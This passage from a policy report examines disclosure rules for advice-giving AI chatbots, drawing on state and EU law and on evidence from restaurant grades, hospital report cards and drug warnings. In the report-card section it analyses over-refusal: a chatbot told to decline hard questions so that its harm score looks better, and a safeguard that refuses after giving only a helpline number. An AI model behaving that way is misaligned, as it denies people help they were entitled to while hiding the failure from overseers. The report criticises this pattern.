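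SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, such as an attack with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A chatbot that told 1,000 people the wrong dose in separate conversations would probably not meet the definition. These laws help explain why system cards cover weapons in much more detail than medicines.

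The European Union's AI Act is more useful to a deployer. Since August 2025 it has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them documentation of what the models can and can't do. A bank that rents a model can therefore expect some of the information it couldn't discover by testing. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, includes a standard form for this documentation. The form covers such things as intended uses, training and energy consumption, but not how often the model mishandles a question about self-harm. Developers give the information to deployers and regulators, but have no duty to publish the form.

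Under the code, developers of the most powerful models also send safety reports to the EU's AI Office, mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Its stricter rules for high-risk systems will cover some medical software but do not apply to it yet.

Colorado has a duty similar to the European one, but it covers software that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether to rent them a flat. Under the August draft, a developer would have to give deployers documents that accurately describe the software's known limits, and any company in between would have to pass them on. A chatbot that advises a tenant on fighting an eviction doesn't decide anything about the tenant, so this rule normally wouldn't help its deployer.

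### Federal law

NPR reported in September 2026 that there is no federal law on AI systems or the companies that develop them. The general ban on deceptive business practices still applies, so a company that advertised a safeguard it didn't have would risk legal action. But a company can comply with that ban by saying nothing about its safeguards. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots. Their answers go to the agency, which has no duty to give users the test results.

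A federal law could override, or preempt, the state ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The order can't itself repeal a state statute. Under the order, the proposed law should spare child safety rules, which would help Adam's Law more than it would help a rule about financial advice to adults.

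The FDA could in principle demand far more from health chatbots. Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease, and the maker's claims are important evidence of that intention. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not for diagnosis or treatment. Congress has exempted some software that supports doctors' decisions, provided the doctors can check its reasoning, but this exemption does not cover software that advises patients. Rather perversely, a company may have to submit evidence to the FDA if it claims its chatbot can diagnose illness, but may avoid this by disclaiming diagnosis, even if millions of people use the chatbot to interpret their symptoms.

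Doctors have had better information about the AI tools they use than patients have. Under a federal rule that took effect in January 2025, companies that supply predictive tools with certified health record software must give users up to 31 pieces of information about each tool. These include its intended use, uses to avoid, and results from tests of validity and fairness. The rule comes close to requiring a model card, but it covers software in clinics and hospitals, not consumer chatbots. In December 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on software companies.

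### Which products the laws cover

Most of the twelve laws cover chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. In California, a companion chatbot must also be capable of meeting a user's "social needs". *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) says this likely includes some general-purpose chatbots, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how a company sells it. But the legislature's analysis of the bill, SB 243, distinguished companion apps from "general-use models such as ChatGPT". Until a court or regulator settles this, a company has some room to argue that its assistant isn't covered.

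The law is clearer for plain advice tools, but worse for their users. A symptom checker that has no personality and forgets each user when the session ends is unlikely to meet anyone's social needs. A bank's debt chatbot might also qualify for California's exemption for bots used only for customer service. Either tool could give disastrous advice without having to disclose anything to the public under these laws.

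Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska have broader laws, which cover chatbots that simulate human conversation. Colorado exempts chatbots limited to a narrow topic, but the examples in its draft rules are simple tasks such as answering a billing question or scheduling an appointment. Advising someone on whether to declare bankruptcy is a much bigger task, so a public chatbot that did so would probably be covered. Even then, its disclosures would concern AI status, professional claims and self-harm. None of the state chatbot laws discussed here requires a deployer to publish how often its medical, legal or financial advice is wrong.

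Future of Privacy Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (2026) describes bills proposed in Utah and Nebraska that would cover chatbots that give human-like responses, are likely to be used by minors and have at least a million monthly users. A user threshold is easy to apply and would include the most popular assistants, but it would miss a small app for cancer patients, whose users may follow its advice more closely.

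### Industry's part in the drafting

NPR reported that technology companies had heavy input into many state bills, and that some of those enacted in 2026 would exempt most of the most popular chatbots. In March, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared similar bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could benefit Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing. Transformer did not establish who wrote the shared wording, and Google did not answer its questions.

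Such an exemption is hard to defend for chatbots that give advice, because someone who asks about mixing two medicines faces the same danger whether the chatbot has its own app or is built into a search engine.

Industry involvement doesn't always produce a weak law, though. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, SB 1119 builds on the framework of a ballot initiative that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, dropped in favour of ordinary legislation. The resulting law has the strictest audit requirements of any discussed here.

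The companies also have a reasonable case for narrower definitions. TechNet, a trade group, asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock job interview meets a social need, and whether remembering earlier questions amounts to a relationship. SB 243's wording doesn't settle either question. TechNet also wanted the Attorney General to be the only enforcer, so that companies could ask one regulator for guidance instead of facing lawsuits over a late notice. Critics reply that attorneys general often lack the staff to enforce such laws.

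Deo (2026) makes the industry's case in *Nebraska's LB 525 As A Model for AI Chatbot Legislation*, a post on a trade association's blog. Nebraska's law lists what it covers and what it exempts, so a company can quickly tell whether it has to comply. It regulates particular features, such as romantic role-play between adults and minors, and avoids a general duty to foresee harm. It also spares developers from liability for violations by other companies that build on their models. This protection seems fair if deployers know what they are building on, but Deo mentions no duty on developers to tell them.

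These arguments are strongest against rules that restrict what a chatbot may say. Tech:NYC, a group whose members include Google and Meta, warns that New York's law could make companies limit tutoring and homework tools, and a vague ban might well have that effect. A vague disclosure rule would do much less harm, since a company unsure whether it was covered could publish its figures and keep offering the product.

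Disclosure rules also raise a constitutional problem. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the law probably forced the companies to express opinions on contested subjects. A rule requiring deployers to report how many of 1,000 suicidal test users received a hotline number should be easier to defend, because that number is a fact about the product.

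## Deciding who should read a disclosure and what it should change

A disclosure changes nothing unless someone uses it, so a drafter has to start by choosing a reader and a decision that the reader is about to make. A legislature could require every deployer to publish how often its medical, legal and financial advice is wrong, and the figures might still not affect anyone's decisions. It is hard to think of anyone who will decide differently after seeing California's annual counts of crisis referrals. A father deciding whether his daughter may use a companion app needs a different document from a hospital comparing three suppliers, and neither document would be much use to an attorney general deciding whom to investigate.

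### How disclosure is supposed to work

*The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) describes disclosure as a chain of events. A government makes companies publish new information. Readers notice it, understand it and act differently. The companies see this change and improve the product, because ignoring it would lose them money or damage their reputation.

Disclosure can fail at any step in the chain, and even when every step works, the result can differ from the one intended. Congress introduced nutrition labels to reduce heart disease and cancer, but many shoppers mainly wanted to lose weight, and some of them bought food that was low in fat and high in calories. Fung and colleagues would say that the labels changed what these shoppers bought but were not effective, because they did not serve Congress's purpose.

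Readers tend to use information if it helps them get something they want, if they can understand it, and if it reaches them when and where they decide. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets all three conditions for someone choosing where to eat, but a hospital's safety record does not, because few patients choose a hospital at leisure.

The readers' response must also matter to the company, and for chatbots this may be the step most likely to fail. A subscriber who learns that a chatbot often misjudges chest pain may sensibly stop asking it about chest pain but keep paying for it to write her emails. The disclosure protects her, but the company loses nothing and has little reason to fix the fault.

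Fung and colleagues rated eight American disclosure systems. They judged company accounts, restaurant grades in Los Angeles and banks' reports on mortgage lending highly effective. Nutrition labels, reports of toxic pollution and safety sheets for workplace chemicals were moderately effective. Report cards on hospital safety and advance notice of factory closures were ineffective.

In several of these systems, organisations used the information more than the public did. Borrowers didn't choose banks by their lending reports, but community groups used the reports to press banks for more loans to minorities, and regulators consulted them when a bank wanted to merge. Home buyers ignored the pollution figures, while Congress and federal regulators seized on them. Workers understood only about 60% of the chemical safety sheets, yet 30% of employers in one survey switched to safer chemicals.

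The ratings are the researchers' own interpretation of mixed evidence, and some look generous. For example, one study they cite attributes the growth in minority lending partly to low interest rates and a good economy. In their later book, *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) examined eighteen disclosure policies and concluded that such policies are frequently ineffective or counterproductive, often because the information is incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people who receive it.

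### The case that disclosure usually fails

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider go much further in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010). They argue that disclosure rarely works because legislators, companies and readers must each perform a series of difficult tasks. Legislators must pick a real problem and the right facts to disclose, companies must assemble and present those facts honestly, and readers must find, understand and use them.

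Their evidence suggests that few people read disclosures. Roughly one person in 1,000 scrolls through the terms of an online contract before agreeing to it, and those who do spend a median of 29 seconds on a page that averages over 2,000 words. One website promised $1,000 in its software licence to a user who responded to the offer, and it took four months and 3,000 downloads before anyone did. More effort by the discloser doesn't necessarily help. In one study, researchers told patients by post how health plans paid their doctors, then phoned to quiz them and repeat the information. Most still couldn't answer more than half the questions correctly.

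*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) concludes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". Part of the harm is political. Disclosure rules cost the government little and win votes from all sides, so legislators may pass one instead of a rule that would protect people who don't read disclosures. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2015) tells lawmakers to work out which problems need regulation and what would help. The obvious remedy for ChatGPT Health's unreliable crisis banner is to make OpenAI fix it.

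The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that they overreach and ignore many cases in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. Bubb's *TMI?*, a review of their book, treats the best design for disclosure as an open question.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider limit their own argument in a way that gives a drafter a more useful reply. They attack rules that require giving a standard set of facts to an inexperienced person facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient offered surgery, but they don't claim that information never helps anyone. Almost nobody reads software licences, which is a strong reason not to rely on ordinary users reading a system card but weak evidence against a rule written for hospital buyers or researchers, who may read such documents as part of their jobs.

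### Restaurant grades

Both sides in this dispute have cited Los Angeles's restaurant hygiene grades as a success. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. In January 1998, the county began giving restaurants letter grades, based on its hygiene inspections, to display in their windows. At first only part of the county required restaurants to display them, but most of its cities added the requirement during the year.

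In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Jin and Leslie studied restaurants' inspection scores, revenue from tax records, and hospital admissions. They found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20% relative to the rest of California. The fall in admissions was important evidence that hygiene had improved, because higher scores alone could have meant that inspectors had become more lenient.

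It has not held up well. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added laboratory-confirmed cases. The added data showed a huge salmonella outbreak across southern California, linked to contaminated eggs, that peaked around 1994 and was fading when Los Angeles introduced the grades. Between 1994 and 1999, reported salmonella cases fell from 25.2 to 11.8 per 100,000 people in Los Angeles and from 24.8 to 11.0 in neighbouring Orange County, which had no restaurant grades.

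Ho and colleagues also ran the original statistical model on the rest of southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None of them had, but the model produced much the same benefit there. The model also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, food-borne illnesses followed the same trend as the other digestive illnesses it used as a comparison. Food-borne illness was falling there while the others were rising. Once the researchers allowed for separate trends and compared Los Angeles with its neighbours, the effect of the grades was close to zero.

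In their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), Jin and Leslie pointed out that illness still fell faster in Los Angeles than in central and northern California. They accepted that the difference between Los Angeles and the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene there too. In *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) questioned whether grades in one county could have cut illness by 20% across the whole region at once. The spillover explanation also fits badly with Orange County, where cases fell by 41% in 1998, twice as much as in Los Angeles.

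Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or revenue, so there is still reason to think diners used the grades and restaurants cared about them. The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% to 83% by 2003. But without the fall in illness as evidence, it is hard to tell whether kitchens became cleaner, inspectors became more lenient, or both.

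Later evidence from elsewhere is more encouraging. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after grading began. Food Safety Magazine describes a survey in which American agencies that graded restaurants reported 61% fewer outbreaks than agencies that did not. Neither comparison is an experiment, and agencies that grade restaurants may also be better at other parts of their job.

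By then, nearly 30 jurisdictions had adopted restaurant grades after the 2003 study, and Ho and colleagues found that officials or commentators had cited the 20% fall in illness in 61% of the debates they identified. A regulator that put letter grades on chatbots should expect people to notice them. To find out whether the grades made anyone safer, the regulator would need evidence of harm from a source other than the grades.

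### Hospital report cards and the incentive to refuse

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery. According to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's summary of a 2003 study by David Dranove and colleagues, surgeons and hospitals became reluctant to treat severely ill patients, costs rose, and outcomes worsened, especially for the sickest. These findings are a warning to anyone who wants to score a chatbot on harm.

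Suppose a surgeon operates on 90 ordinary patients, of whom 2% die, and ten very ill ones, of whom 20% die. Her published death rate is 3.8%. If she turns the ten away, it falls to 2%. But if 40% of such patients die without surgery, we would expect four of the ten to die instead of two, and her published rate would not include those deaths.

Report cards are adjusted for how ill each patient was to prevent this, but some doctors thought the adjustment was inaccurate, and a surgeon who distrusts it still has a reason to avoid risky cases. The cards may have done some good. Fung and colleagues report that more of the severely ill patients were treated at better hospitals, although Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe the opposite pattern. Other studies found that care improved, but their results are hard to interpret because death rates among surgical patients can also fall when surgeons stop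 operating on the sickest.

Few patients knew about the cards or used them, but surgeons changed their behaviour, so a published score can do harm even when its intended readers ignore it. Disclosure can also do good before anyone reads it, as when manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out.

A chatbot can turn people away more easily than a surgeon can. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about a medicine they may have taken wrongly, and it gives useful advice to 950 and harmful advice to 50. The deployer then instructs it to decline the 500 hardest questions, which had produced 45 of the harmful answers. Five harmful answers remain, which looks like a 90% improvement. But 455 people have lost advice that would have helped them, and some of them have no doctor to ask.

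The false alarm rate covers only harmless cases, so publishing it would not show when a safeguard fails someone in danger. Suppose a user has taken too many pills and needs to hear that the dose is dangerous and that she should call an ambulance. If the chatbot gave her a general helpline number and refused to say anything else, the safeguard would still count as having acted. A disclosure should therefore report, for the same set of cases, how many people received useful help, how many the chatbot turned away and how many it put at risk.

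Companies can also neglect whatever the score leaves out. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite a study of nursing homes that moved effort from unreported kinds of care to reported ones, with no sign that overall quality improved. Leslie himself cautioned, in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article (2005), that health plans might change their behaviour to win the best grade even if the criteria were poor. A deployer scored only on suicide prevention could likewise neglect debt advice.

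### Four readers

Users have to decide whether to ask a chatbot about a problem, and then whether to act on the answer. They have only seconds and are sometimes frightened, so they need to see beside the conversation whether the product often fails on this kind of question and what to do instead. A parent setting up an account may have a few minutes and could use a little more detail, such as how the age check works and how often it mistakes a child for an adult.

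Asking people what they want to know is a sensible start, but it isn't enough. *Building Trust* (2026) describes five public deliberations in Michigan about labels for AI tools used in medical care. The 159 participants received a booklet in advance, attended a five-and-a-half-hour session and each divided 21 points among ten possible items. Privacy received the most points (500), followed by whether the tool works for all patients (439), whether it meets standards for safety and effectiveness (432) and whether it improves health (410).

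Many participants gave safety less emphasis because they assumed somebody had already checked it. That assumption would be unsafe for a consumer chatbot. A label based only on their votes might leave out the fact its readers were most wrong about.

Professionals and institutions choose products for other people. A hospital or debt charity may have weeks to compare suppliers. It needs sensitivity and false alarm rates for people like its own clients, the settings used in the tests, and a list of safeguards it must supply itself. The chemical safety sheets are an encouraging precedent, since they worked better between manufacturers and business customers than for workers. A family doctor whose patient asks about a chatbot during an appointment may have a minute, so she needs something closer to the user's version.

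In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) asked 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers in Europe about 24 things they might want to know about a medical AI device. Patients put data protection first, followed by whether anyone had tested that the device works. Health professionals put protection against intruders first and the types of patient missing from the tests second. They ranked a connection to the regional health system fourth, while patients ranked it nineteenth.

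These rankings are rough because each person rated only two items, so the health professionals' ranking rests on about ten ratings per item. The finding that respondents on average considered all 24 items relevant is more reliable. But a disclosure that covered all 24 would be the sort of document that Ben-Shahar and Schneider say nobody reads.

Outside researchers decide what to test and whether to believe a company's claims. They have months to work through long documents, but a summary is of little use to them. They need the test cases or a good sample of them, the scoring rules, the exact version of the product and the raw counts. Without such data, checking a claim can take years, as it did in the Los Angeles dispute. Nearly 15 years passed before anyone re-examined the finding about illness, partly because hospital data were hard to obtain, and Ho and colleagues had to collect decades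 of state disease reports by hand. A chatbot may change many times before an outsider finishes work like that.

Regulators decide whom to investigate, what to make a company fix and whether to set a minimum standard. They can often demand confidential records, so staff time limits them more than access to information. An office that can spend only a few days on each company needs figures that every company calculates in the same way, the number of conversations each figure is based on, and notice of any sudden change. Bank regulators used lending reports partly because they already had to decide whether to approve mergers. Most chatbot regulators make no such decision routinely, so a law that requires companies to send them annual reports should also specify when regulators must review the reports and what action they can take.

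### Writing in layers

No single document can suit both a reader with ten seconds and one with six months. Deployers can instead write in layers: a few lines in the product for users, several pages for buyers, and a full record for researchers and regulators, with some material that only regulators see. The three systems that Fung and colleagues judged highly effective all offered different layers of information to different users. Few investors read a company's full accounts, but analysts do, and their advice reaches people who never read the accounts themselves.

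Layers also help readers find information, which is hard in long documents. The EU's AI Act prescribes twelve sections for the instructions that accompany high-risk systems. When Spagnolli and colleagues asked people where they would look to learn which patients should not use a device, the most popular section attracted only 44% of respondents. A patient could miss that warning even though the company had published it.

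The main danger is that companies will put the reassuring material in the short version and the failures in the long one. Adam's Law already allows this in its public audit summaries. A drafter can reduce the risk by naming the figures that must appear in every version. If a chatbot fails to recommend urgent care in one emergency out of five, the company should tell users so in those words and include the cases behind the figure in the researchers' version.

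Layers also cost money, because somebody must update all of them whenever the model or its instructions change, or the short version will be out of date. A small charity could reuse the developer's test record for a rented model, but it would still have to test its own banner and instructions. Its users would also have to divide their attention among more notices.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider complain that when a disclosure fails, its supporters usually respond by adding to it. A drafter can guard against this by requiring a test of the user's layer before it becomes compulsory, as researchers have tested drug labels. If people who see a line about missed emergencies are no better than others at recognizing when to call a doctor, the regulator should drop the line and require the company to make its AI miss fewer emergencies.

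## Telling users what the product is for and where it fails: the drug label

American prescription drugs come with disclosures in layers. Each drug has a full label written for doctors, with a short summary at the top. Some also carry a boxed warning, and many come with a Medication Guide, a leaflet that the pharmacist gives the patient. Researchers have tested several of these layers on readers or tracked what happened after they changed, so a regulator writing rules for chatbots can draw on that evidence.

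### What a drug label contains

The full label has 17 sections in a fixed order, as Wang, Davis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*. It begins with the drug's approved uses and doses, then lists who should not take it, what harm it can do and which other drugs it interacts with. Later sections cover groups such as pregnant women and children, and section 14 reports the clinical trials. The summary at the top gives major recent changes, so a doctor who already knows the drug can see what is new without rereading the whole label.

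Before the FDA approves a drug label, its reviewers can compare it with the trial data, while a reader of a system card usually has only the developer's description of its tests. But FDA approval doesn't guarantee a complete label. Schwartz and Woloshin (2013), in *The Drug Facts Box*, give the example of Zometa, which treats dangerously high calcium in cancer patients. Its label warned that an unapproved 8 mg dose damaged the kidneys, but not that deaths in the trials rose from 19% to 33% at that dose. Wang and colleagues, who include Woloshin, cite a study which found that labels for new cancer drugs mentioned fewer than half of the uncertainties that FDA reviewers had thought important.

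The facts missing from the drug labels were already in the FDA's published review documents, which often run to hundreds of pages. Similarly, the notice in a chat window could easily omit facts that are in the system card.

### Matching the label to a chatbot

Several people have proposed similar labels for AI. In 2020, Mark Sendak and colleagues at Duke University designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for hospital software, using a sepsis-prediction tool as their example. That tool has a single purpose, and trained staff read its label. A general chatbot has many uses and no trained staff to read its label, but most parts of a drug label still suggest something its deployer could disclose.

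| Part of the drug label | What a chatbot deployer could state | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Approved uses | Which kinds of advice the deployer has tested, and which it hasn't | People can ask about anything, and nobody approves the uses |
| Dose | The longest conversation in the safety tests | Nobody prescribes a length, and users don't plan one |
| Who should not take it | People for whom the safeguards often fail, such as teenagers whom the age check takes for adults | The deployer may not know who is asking, and the user may have no alternative |
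| Warnings | How often the product misses an emergency, and what the user should do instead | The danger depends on how the user words the question |
| Trial evidence | The number of cases, who wrote them and the result for each kind of advice | Most tests grade the answers and don't follow what happens to people |
| Recent changes | The date of each change to the model, instructions or filters, and its effect on safety | Changes are frequent, and a deployer that rents its model may not hear of them |

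The drug label is hard to adapt to chatbots mainly because a chatbot has no single use. The FDA approves a drug separately for each condition, on evidence about that condition, whereas ChatGPT has thousands of uses. Even a handful of uses can be too many for a short summary. When FDA medical officers tried writing one-page drug summaries in a pilot, they liked the idea but struggled with drugs that had several uses or several trials.

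A deployer could instead list the most common kinds of advice people seek from its product, such as advice about symptoms, medicines, debts, tenancy and distress, and give the evidence for each. "Not tested" would be an acceptable entry, and would have given the debt charity choosing between Astra and Sol information that was missing from OpenAI's system card.

The label's list of uses should be based on what people do with the product, because a company that chose its own list could leave out almost everything, much as OpenAI disclaims diagnosis for ChatGPT Health. Doctors do prescribe drugs for unapproved uses, but they have training and can examine the patient. People who use a chatbot for an untested purpose usually do so without an expert's help.

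Conversation length is the closest equivalent to a dose, since OpenAI has admitted that its safeguards can weaken as conversations grow. A deployer could state on the label that the tests stopped at 20 messages. This would help a researcher or a parent, but a suicidal person at message 150 is unlikely to remember the label and close the window. The deployer is in a much better position to act on this limit, for instance by rechecking long conversations for signs of danger.

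A company can also change a chatbot overnight, whereas a tablet bought in September should be the same as one bought in March. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that medical disclaimers and refusals to recommend remedies varied more with the date and the chatbot than with the health complaint. The researchers suspected that updates were the cause. A chatbot label therefore needs a date and a version, and the deployer should withdraw the label's figures when a change to the chatbot makes them unreliable.

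### The Drug Facts Box

The Medication Guide for Abilify, an antipsychotic that doctors also add to antidepressants for hard-to-treat depression, is typical of what patients get. It lists nausea, insomnia and restlessness without giving how common each one is, and it includes no information on how well the drug works.

Schwartz and Woloshin put the missing numbers into a one-page table they call a Drug Facts Box, which compares outcomes for people who took a drug and people who did not. In two six-week trials, adding Abilify gave an extra 11% of patients an important improvement in their depression. It also gave an extra 21% akathisia, a severe restlessness that makes it hard to keep still. Sensible patients could reach different decisions from those two numbers, and the box is more or less meant to let them do so.

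To find out whether such a table helps, the researchers showed 231 Americans advertisements for two heartburn drugs (Wiencke, *Drug info boxes contain "just the facts, ma'am"*). The advertisements shown to 109 randomly chosen people had a Drug Facts Box for each drug, while those shown to the other 122 had the standard small print about risks and side effects. The researchers invented the brand names so that nobody could rely on a familiar one, but they used data from real drugs, one of which clearly worked better.

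Of the people who saw the boxes, 68% chose the better drug, compared with 31% of those who saw the standard text. In the first group, 70% recognised that one drug was a lot more effective, compared with 8% in the second. In a companion trial on drugs that prevent heart disease, 65% of the people without boxes overestimated one drug's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

These results are impressive, but the trial compared the box with standard text that gave no figures for how well the drugs worked. It therefore shows that people can use such figures when given them, but not whether a table works better than a plain sentence with the same numbers. The participants were also choosing between made-up brands in a survey, with nothing at stake. Schwartz and Woloshin invented the box, ran the trials, and co-founded and own shares in a company called Informulary, so a replication by someone else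 would be especially useful.

Two later trials, each with 2,944 people, tested different wordings. In one, percentages alone worked at least as well as percentages combined with counts of people. The other added a brief explanation of what the evidence could not establish, such as that lowering cholesterol is not the same as preventing heart attacks. With the explanation, 71% of participants chose a drug that reduced heart attacks over one that had only reduced cholesterol, compared with 59% without it. A chatbot label might get a similar benefit from a line saying that the company tested its product only on invented cases.

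The FDA didn't adopt the box, despite good evidence for it. An FDA advisory committee supported it and Congress told the agency to consider it, but by 2013 the FDA had said it needed another three to five years to study the question. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that Medication Guides still leave out benefits. A legislature that wants particular numbers on a chatbot label should probably require them in the statute, because an agency told only to consider them may not act for a decade or more.

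Labels for medicines sold without a prescription are in one way a closer comparison, because people can read and act on them without a doctor. In *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, Catlin and Brass (2018) found that the standard format for these labels works less well when readers have to combine several pieces of information, and that it adapts poorly to older people and those who read badly. "Don't rely on this for emergencies, unless a nurse has already assessed you, or for children under five" would be a bad chatbot warning for the same reason, since it makes a frightened reader combine several conditions when one fact and one action would be enough.

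### What boxed warnings do

A Drug Facts Box is supposed to help people weigh a drug's benefits against its harms. A boxed warning, which the FDA introduced in 1979, is blunter. In *US Food and Drug Administration black box warnings*, Bindel and Seifert (2026) counted 626 drugs with boxed warnings and cited evidence that prescribers often fail to follow them. The effects differ greatly from drug to drug, but a few well-studied cases show that a warning can change behaviour a lot, and not always for the better.

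In March 2020, the FDA announced a boxed warning that montelukast, a common asthma drug, might cause psychiatric problems, including suicidal thoughts. *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma* (Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues, 2026) followed insurance records for roughly 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month. The rate at which patients started the drug fell by nearly 30% almost at once and stayed down. The share of patients already taking it fell by only about 5% over more than two years.

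The pandemic began in the same month, which makes American medical data from 2020 hard to interpret. But use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising, so the warning probably caused much of the change. It is less clear whether the warning protected anyone, because studies disagree about whether montelukast causes psychiatric problems.

The difference between new and existing patients may matter for chatbots. People who have taken a drug for years without trouble have some reason to discount a warning, and other treatments had already failed many of these patients. Someone who has asked ChatGPT about her health every week for a year may discount a warning too. If so, a warning would do the most good the first time a person asks about symptoms or debts, before she gets into the habit of asking.

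Varenicline, which helps people stop smoking, is a less encouraging case. The FDA published a safety notice about suicidal thoughts in November 2007, a public health advisory in February 2008 and a boxed warning in July 2009. In *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use* (2019), Desai, Good and colleagues found that use fell by 68.7% among military veterans in the year after the advisory, and by 38.0% among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Most of the fall therefore came before the boxed warning. Use among veterans fell by a further 18.5% in the year after that warning.

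In 2016 a large trial found no significant increase in psychiatric problems among people taking varenicline, and that December the FDA removed the warning, which had been in place for more than seven years. Desai and colleagues estimate that the fall in use may have led to 454 deaths among veterans who would otherwise have stopped smoking. They accept that this figure is speculative. They assumed that use would have stayed at its 2008 level, and they took quitting and death rates from other groups of patients.

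It is also unclear how much of the fall the FDA caused. Newspapers covered the story heavily, and Congress held a hearing on varenicline with "suicide-inducing drug" in its title. The veterans' health service then issued its own warnings and made doctors assess patients for suicide risk before prescribing the drug. A suicide warning on a chatbot could cause similar alarm, and the regulator would have little control over how far it spread.

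The longest dispute concerns antidepressants and young people. In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning that antidepressants could increase suicidal thinking and behaviour in children and adolescents, and it later extended the warning to young adults. The agency's analysis of 372 trials with nearly 100,000 participants found a significant increase only in people under 18. It found no sign of an increase in adults over 24, and the drugs seemed to protect people aged 65 and over.

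Fornaro, Anastasia and colleagues (2019) argue in *The FDA "Black Box" Warning on Antidepressant Suicide Risk in Young Adults* that the warning did more harm than good. Prescriptions fell, especially for the young. The drop was nearly half according to the research the paper cites, although figures cited by Desai and colleagues imply about a third. The expected growth in talking therapy didn't happen. A Swedish study of 845 suicides among people aged 10 to 19 concluded that the warning may have increased suicides by leaving some young people untreated.

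Fornaro and colleagues also describe two of their own patients, both in their twenties, who refused antidepressants partly because of what they had read about suicide. Both later attempted suicide, and recovered after starting the drugs. These cases show how a warning could do harm, but not how often it does. The researchers concede that a rise in suicides after prescriptions fell would not prove that the fall caused the rise. The risk to under-18s in the trials was real, so the FDA could hardly have withheld it.

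Still, the dispute suggests that a warning should also cover the risk of going without the product. In 2007 the FDA added to the antidepressant warning that depression itself increases the risk of suicide, which patients need to know when deciding whether to take the drug. Someone warned off a chatbot may end up with a doctor, a search engine or no help at all, and a warning that offers no alternative leaves which one to chance.

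### Disclaimers on AI answers

The usual AI disclaimer is weak compared with a boxed warning, and it has been disappearing. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* put 500 medical questions to each model three times and found that the share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the comparison is shaky evidence of a decline across the industry. But the share also fell among OpenAI's models, to 16.5% for GPT-4 and zero for GPT-4.5.

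Even the earlier disclaimers were often missing where a mistake could kill. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions.

A newer count seems to show the opposite. Reis (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, reports a July 2025 test in which four models answered 227 questions that patients had sent to online doctors. Of the 908 answers, 97% included advice to consult a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse.

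The two results are compatible because the studies counted different things. The earlier one looked for statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" and excluded suggestions to see a doctor. Chatbots seem to have stopped describing their own limits but still refer people elsewhere. The referrals are surely more useful, since they at least give people something to do.

But it may not tell readers much about their own case. The models did refer patients more urgently when the problem was more urgent. Human raters judged that 77 of the 227 patients could start with self-care or wait, but GPT-4o told patients to see a professional, either plainly or urgently, in 88% of its answers. Even if all its milder answers went to those 77 patients, it must still have told about 50 of them to see a professional. The ratings of the answers are also approximate, because GPT-4o did most of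 the rating and agreed only moderately to substantially with doctors.

Experiments on whether disclaimers change what people do are small and mostly discouraging. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people about 15 invented chatbot answers to health questions. Depending on the scenario, 50% to 89% said they would seek a second opinion when the answer had a disclaimer, compared with 41% to 88% when it did not.

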